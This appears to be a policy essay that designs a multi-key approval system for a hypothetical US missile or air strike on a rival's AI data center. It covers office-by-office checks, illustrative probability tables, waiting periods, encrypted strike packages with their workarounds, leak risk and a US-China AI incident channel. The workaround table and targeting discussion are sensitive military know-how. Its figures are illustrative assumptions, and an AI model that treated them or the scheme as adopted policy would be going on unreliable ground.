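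The leaders of the country under attack would have much less time. A warning system can't show whether an incoming missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States used ballistic missiles against Chinese data centers, it could take months to decide and still leave China's leaders only minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

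## How could several keys govern a strike on an AI data center?

A government that has months to decide on a strike can ask several officials to check the case for it. In ordinary American strikes, one person generally has the authority to approve an attack, either a task force commander or someone the commander designates. Nobody appears to have published a plan that would require several key-holders to consent before a strike on an AI data center, so the design below draws on nuclear and cyber precedents. No government has adopted it, and its probabilities are illustrative.

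The nearest published idea comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which suggests that the United States could reassure rivals with a law that gave Congress closer oversight of any first strike. That strike would exploit a decisive advantage that the United States had already gained through AI, whereas a strike on a data center would try to stop a rival from gaining one. The paper argues that a president who defied such a law would face greater political consequences. It also notes that presidents have sometimes started "limited" operations without asking Congress, subject to the War Powers Resolution, which requires a report within 48 hours and an end to the fighting within 60 days. Missiles could destroy a data center in one night, before either deadline.

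### A separate question for each office

If four officials all answer the question "Should we strike?", they will probably read the same briefing, and one error in it could mislead them all. It would be safer to give each official's office a different question and require it to find its own evidence.

| Question | Possible American key-holder | What would justify a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right site, and is it doing the suspected work? | An intelligence agency that did not propose the target | Recent evidence from at least two independent sources |
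| Has the project crossed the threshold? | A technical panel from government laboratories | Measurements, documents or test results that meet a written definition |
| Is the strike lawful, and what harm would it do to civilians? | The attorney general, advised by military lawyers | A written opinion and an estimate of the harm |
| Have milder measures failed? | The State Department | A record of what the government tried and how the rival responded |

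If all four offices consent, the president may order the strike. Their consent is not a recommendation, and the president can still refuse if the strike seems unwise.

A strike on an Iranian school during the war with Iran showed why a separate key should cover the address. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, and the officials responsible for it, arguing that nobody had updated the database. A data center can also change its tenants or its work without looking different from above. The office that checks the site should therefore have to state when somebody last confirmed its use, and should not rely on the database that produced the target.

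Some sites will be hard to judge even with fresh evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could learn little from a data center's power consumption if the center also ran other power-hungry work. An attacker interpreting the same readings from a distance would have at least as much trouble.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a threshold, or red line, should be something others can monitor, that governments should communicate it clearly, and that it should relate to the activity they want to prevent. Its example is training a model that reaches some advanced level of ability in cyberattacks. The paper leaves open which activities would work as red lines. Even the most obvious candidate, AI that speeds up its own development, would arrive gradually, as Delaney points out. The technical panel therefore needs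 a written definition before any crisis, or its members may adjust the definition to fit the case at hand. CNAS has recommended that the US government track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for leading AI systems, which would give the panel a standard to measure against.

The attorney general would first have to decide whether the United States could use force at all, and then whether the building was a lawful target. The first question arises because an American strike on China in peacetime would presumably start an armed conflict. Just Security concluded that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain itself started one with both countries. On the second question, UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* notes that modern armed forces depend on data centers to train and run AI and to store and move data. Many sites will therefore have some military use, but that alone should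 not settle whether a site is a lawful target. The estimate of civilian harm should list the services that would fail, such as a hospital's records or a bank's payments, as well as the people likely to be in the building.

The State Department's question is the easiest to answer dishonestly, because an official who opposed the strike could always propose further talks and withhold consent forever. To prevent this, the department could be required to show that the rival had received a specific offer and a fixed time to respond. The offer could involve measures that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, such as inspections or joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together.

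### Unanimity, majorities and vetoes

Suppose a proposed strike has one fatal fault, such as aiming at the wrong building, and each office judges its own question independently and gets it wrong one time in ten. The chance that the strike is approved depends heavily on how many offices have to agree.

| Rule | Strike with one fatal fault goes ahead | Sound strike blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All four offices, with one official deciding in each | 7.3% | 34.4% |
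| Any three of the four offices | 75.3% | 5.2% |
| All four offices, each deciding by two votes of three | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Requiring approval from any three of four offices works badly because each office judges a different question. If the only fault in a strike plan is the address, the technical panel, the lawyers and the diplomats will usually approve it, rightly, because the parts they review are sound. They will then outvote the one office that has noticed the missiles would hit the wrong building. K-of-n authorization, in which any k of n key-holders can approve, works when they all judge the same thing, so it belongs inside each office. For example, if any two of three analysts can confirm the address, the strike can still go ahead when one of them is ill or out of reach.

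Under a veto rule, the strike would go ahead unless an office objected before a deadline. If every office answered, this would give the same result as requiring unanimous consent, but the rule treats silence as approval. If each office failed to answer one time in five, a strike with one fatal fault would go ahead about 22 percent of the time, even though the other offices would sometimes object by mistake.

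A veto is more useful for stopping an approved strike. As with a cyber operation, any one office should be able to halt it. The offices could then consider the new objection together, and the strike would resume only if all four consented again.

### What a waiting period buys

Legal and diplomatic questions aside, a preventive strike depends on several facts, including that the project is at the site, that the site is training the new model, and that the model will cross the threshold. If each of these three is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. At 95 percent each, the chance is about 86 percent.

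Waiting gives people time to discover which claims are false. Take 1,000 proposed strikes in which each of the three claims is 80 percent likely to be true. All three are true in 512 of them, and at least one is false in the other 488. Suppose the offices use the waiting period to check each claim, and their checks catch 79 percent of the false claims without rejecting any true ones. A claim that survives is 95 percent likely to be true. About 597 proposals pass all three checks. Of these, 512 are sound and 85 are mistaken, so the wait prevents 403 of the 488 mistaken strikes.

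The wait will make some sound strikes come too late, perhaps because the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere. If missing a sound strike does as much harm as making a mistaken one, the wait is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above about 79 percent (403 divided by 512). Someone who fears a rival's superintelligence may think that missing a sound strike is ten times as bad as making a mistaken one. The wait is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 8 percent. Someone who thinks a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war will accept almost any delay. Much of the disagreement over waiting periods is about how bad each of these two harms would be.

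A second waiting period is harder to justify, because only 85 mistaken strikes remain to be caught and the delay puts up to 512 sound ones at risk. Even if the second round of checks caught every mistake, and a mistaken strike were as harmful as a missed sound one, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the opportunity during that time were below about 17 percent. A sensible rule might therefore require one short wait, perhaps a week, and allow an extension only if an office could name the evidence it expected to receive.

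The three facts may not be independent. If they all came from one informant who was either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chance that all three were true would be 80 percent, rather than the 51 percent for independent facts. But asking the same informant again would not catch any errors, so the offices should begin by finding out where each claim came from.

### Approvals that lapse

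Evidence also goes out of date. Suppose that the three facts are each 95 percent likely when the offices approve a strike, and that each true fact has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming false each day. The developer might move the project, for example, or switch the site to serving customers. The chance that all three facts hold is 86 percent at approval, 69 percent after two weeks, and 55 percent after 30 days, by which time the government has lost nearly everything it gained by checking.

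Each approval should therefore name one target, the weapons commanders may use and the dates between which they may attack. It should lapse on the last date unless the offices renew it with fresh evidence. Approval for the site might last only a few days, while the finding about the threshold could last longer, since a project that has developed a dangerous ability is unlikely to lose it.

Each approval should cover only one target, though this may be slow for a campaign against dozens of sites. If planners identified 40 sites with 95 percent confidence in each, they should expect two to be wrong, and approving the whole list with a single signature would make those two hard to spot. The technical panel can judge the project once, but someone has to check the address and the expected civilian harm for every building.

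Commanders should also be required, as far as possible, to use weapons they can recall. That favors aircraft over ballistic missiles, which the rival might also mistake for a nuclear attack. If an aircraft loses contact with headquarters, its crew should turn back. That rule would be dangerous for nuclear retaliation, because an enemy could stop the response by jamming radios. In a preventive strike, it would usually only delay the attack, because the data center will still be there the next day.

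### Where a lock could go

Officials could break these rules, so a designer might want equipment to enforce some of them. The natural place for this is the strike package, which is the set of forces, weapons, target data and orders that planners assemble for one attack. Planners could encrypt part of the package and use threshold secret sharing to divide the key among the offices.

| Where the lock sits | What it holds back | How someone could get around it |
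|---|---|---|
| Target data | The exact points to hit and the routes past air defenses | Rebuild the data from satellite images and public records |
| Mission file for an aircraft or missile | The instructions for flying the approved attack | Load another file, or use a weapon that accepts coordinates directly |
| Cyber payload | The code that does the damage | Write new code, or use a tool that nobody locked |
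| The bomb or missile itself | Nothing, because conventional weapons generally have no PAL | No work-around needed |

Encrypted target data would hinder a small group more than a government. Anyone can find a large data center on a map, and a crew can enter coordinates into many types of guided bomb. It takes more work to plan routes past air defenses or to find the one building whose loss would shut down a whole campus. If the planners had destroyed their unencrypted copies, a rogue officer might need weeks to repeat that work, which would give others time to notice.

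Fitting PALs to ordinary bombs would be expensive and would probably make them less reliable in the wars they are meant for. It would also achieve little, because armed forces have thousands of such weapons and all of them would need locks. A president blocked by a lock on one unit's files could order another unit to attack with different weapons. Equipment can therefore protect this system against subordinates, but only law and officers who know that the approvals are missing can restrain the president.

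### Speed, deterrence and leaks

Lawyers and analysts can do most of their work while the planners do theirs, so the extra keys need not add much delay. The hard case is a finished model that is about to be copied, and the rule could allow a shorter wait then, such as 24 hours. But the person proposing the strike should not be able to declare the emergency, because people who want to act usually think it is urgent. The technical panel could confirm the deadline instead.

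The effect on deterrence is less clear. Delaney notes that the United States might dismiss a Chinese threat because many of China's past "final warnings" came to little. A rival might likewise discount an American threat that any of four offices could block. But deterrence also depends on the rival believing that it will not be attacked if it stays below the threshold. A rival gains little by holding back if it expects an attack on suspicion alone, so a demanding approval process gives it more reason to hold back.

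Publishing the questions could also help a rival manipulate the answers. It might move hospital records into the same building as the training run, so that the American lawyers would conclude that a strike would cause too much civilian harm. The United States could publish the general rule and the threshold but keep its standards of evidence secret. That would make manipulation harder, though a rival could still guess that hospitals matter.

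Requiring several keys creates a serious risk of leaks, because more people must know about the strike. Suppose five people know about it and each has a 2 percent chance of revealing it. The chance of a leak is about 10 percent. With 30 people, including the staff of four offices, it rises to about 45 percent. If the rival learned of the plan, it could copy the model to another site, evacuate its engineers and prepare its air defenses. It might even attack first.

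The government can reduce the risk of leaks by telling each office only what it needs to know. The technical panel needs to know about the foreign project but not the aircraft or date of the strike. The lawyers need to know the target and the weapons but not the identity of an informant. But an official who sees only one part of the plan may miss an error in another. For a strike on a nuclear-armed country, a higher risk of leaks still seems more tolerable than having only five people check the case.

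### The president's authority

A president could adopt this system by directive, but the same president or a successor could quickly cancel it. Congress could make it law by denying funds for strikes that lacked the approvals, as the Peters and Markey bills would do for nuclear first use. The president would probably claim the power to order limited operations, as the White House did over Iran, but an attack on Chinese territory might not stay limited.

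The constitutional objection is stronger against the State Department's key than against those held by the offices that check the site and the threshold. Those offices establish facts and leave the choice to the president, but the State Department's key would let a cabinet officer block a strike to give diplomacy more time, a policy judgment that voters elected the president to make. One compromise would let the president overrule the State Department in writing, with the reasons sent to congressional leaders before the strike. There is much less reason to let the president overrule a factual finding, such as that the target is the wrong building.

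A president could still dismiss an official who refused and appoint someone more compliant. Putting career staff on the panels would make this slower and more noticeable. A law could also require a new waiting period whenever a key-holder was replaced.

### Responsibility and routine

When several people sign the same order, each may feel that the others are responsible for it. Giving each key-holder a separate question to answer helps, because if the missiles hit the wrong building, investigators will know which office approved the address. Each key-holder should have to sign a short statement of reasons, and the president should receive any dissent from within the panels. The president signs last and remains responsible for the decision, even if the experts approved it.

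Recent practice gives more reason to worry about routine. Buzatu writes that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped identify, locate and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during American operations in Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to question each one. Small Wars Journal repeats a report in *The New Yorker* that a person using Maven needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

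ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, and argues that it is strongest in the conditions that make autonomous weapons useful, such as the need for fast decisions. Some lawmakers want to address the problem earlier, during mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to that stage. But requiring a human to take part does not ensure that the human looks carefully. If all four offices worked from the same AI-generated summary, they could all miss the same error.

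Strikes on data centers would be rare, so key-holders would form their habits in exercises and in renewals of old plans. Both could become as routine as checking the seals in a launch center. The government could test for inattention by planting errors in some exercise files, such as an outdated address or a hospital missing from the list of users. If a panel approved four of 20 faulty files, its error rate would be about 20 percent. The sample would be small, but Congress and the president would learn more from this estimate than from an assurance that the officials were careful.

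### Should an ally hold a key?

An allied government that held a key would be more independent than any cabinet officer, because an American president can't dismiss it. It may also have its own spies and technical experts, and it would have good reason to be careful if the rival could retaliate against its territory. Britain held such a key for the Thor missiles.

An ally would have comparable power over a conventional strike only if it controlled something the attack needed, such as an air base. The United States could often attack from a submarine or from its own territory instead, and the need for the ally's consent would then rest on a promise that a president could break. An ally that relied on American intelligence would also add little protection against a false report.

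Consulting allies about the facts may be more practical than giving them a veto. The United States could ask one or two close allies whether their own evidence supported the claims about the site and the threshold, without telling them the date of the attack. If an ally disagreed, the American offices would have to explain the difference before they approved the strike. Consultation would still increase the number of people who could leak, and an ally might guess why Washington was asking.

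### Asking the rival first

A government could also put the question to the country it was considering attacking. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the White House announcement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement from the Chinese side. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments had first discussed the subject during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

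Officials created the channel for AI incidents, not for questions about a secret training run. In October, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported what specialists thought it might be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was one likely trigger. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought it would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

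The same technical staff could also help before a strike by putting precise questions to people able to understand them. They might ask what a named site was training and whether inspectors could visit within a week. An offer of access would be much stronger evidence than a denial, since China would deny having a dangerous project whether or not it had one. Suppose American analysts think a dangerous project is 80 percent likely. They estimate that China would admit inspectors half the time if the site were harmless, but only one time in 20 if it were dangerous. If China agrees, the chance that the project is dangerous falls to about 29 percent even before the visit. If China refuses, the chance rises only to 88 percent, because a government may have other reasons to keep foreigners out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, for example, that inspections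 are much harder when a data center is part of a military installation.

Asking would also warn China that the site was under suspicion, and a detailed question might reveal how the Americans had learned about it. The Americans should ask early, while the project is still far from the threshold and China would gain less from the warning. A question asked the day before an attack would also look like an ultimatum.

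The two sides may not yet be able to raise such a question through the channel. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but by early December there was no public sign that the channel was operating.

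According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent did report one new understanding between the two leaders at that meeting, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. One official's hurried approval would satisfy the wording Bessent gave, as it would the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.
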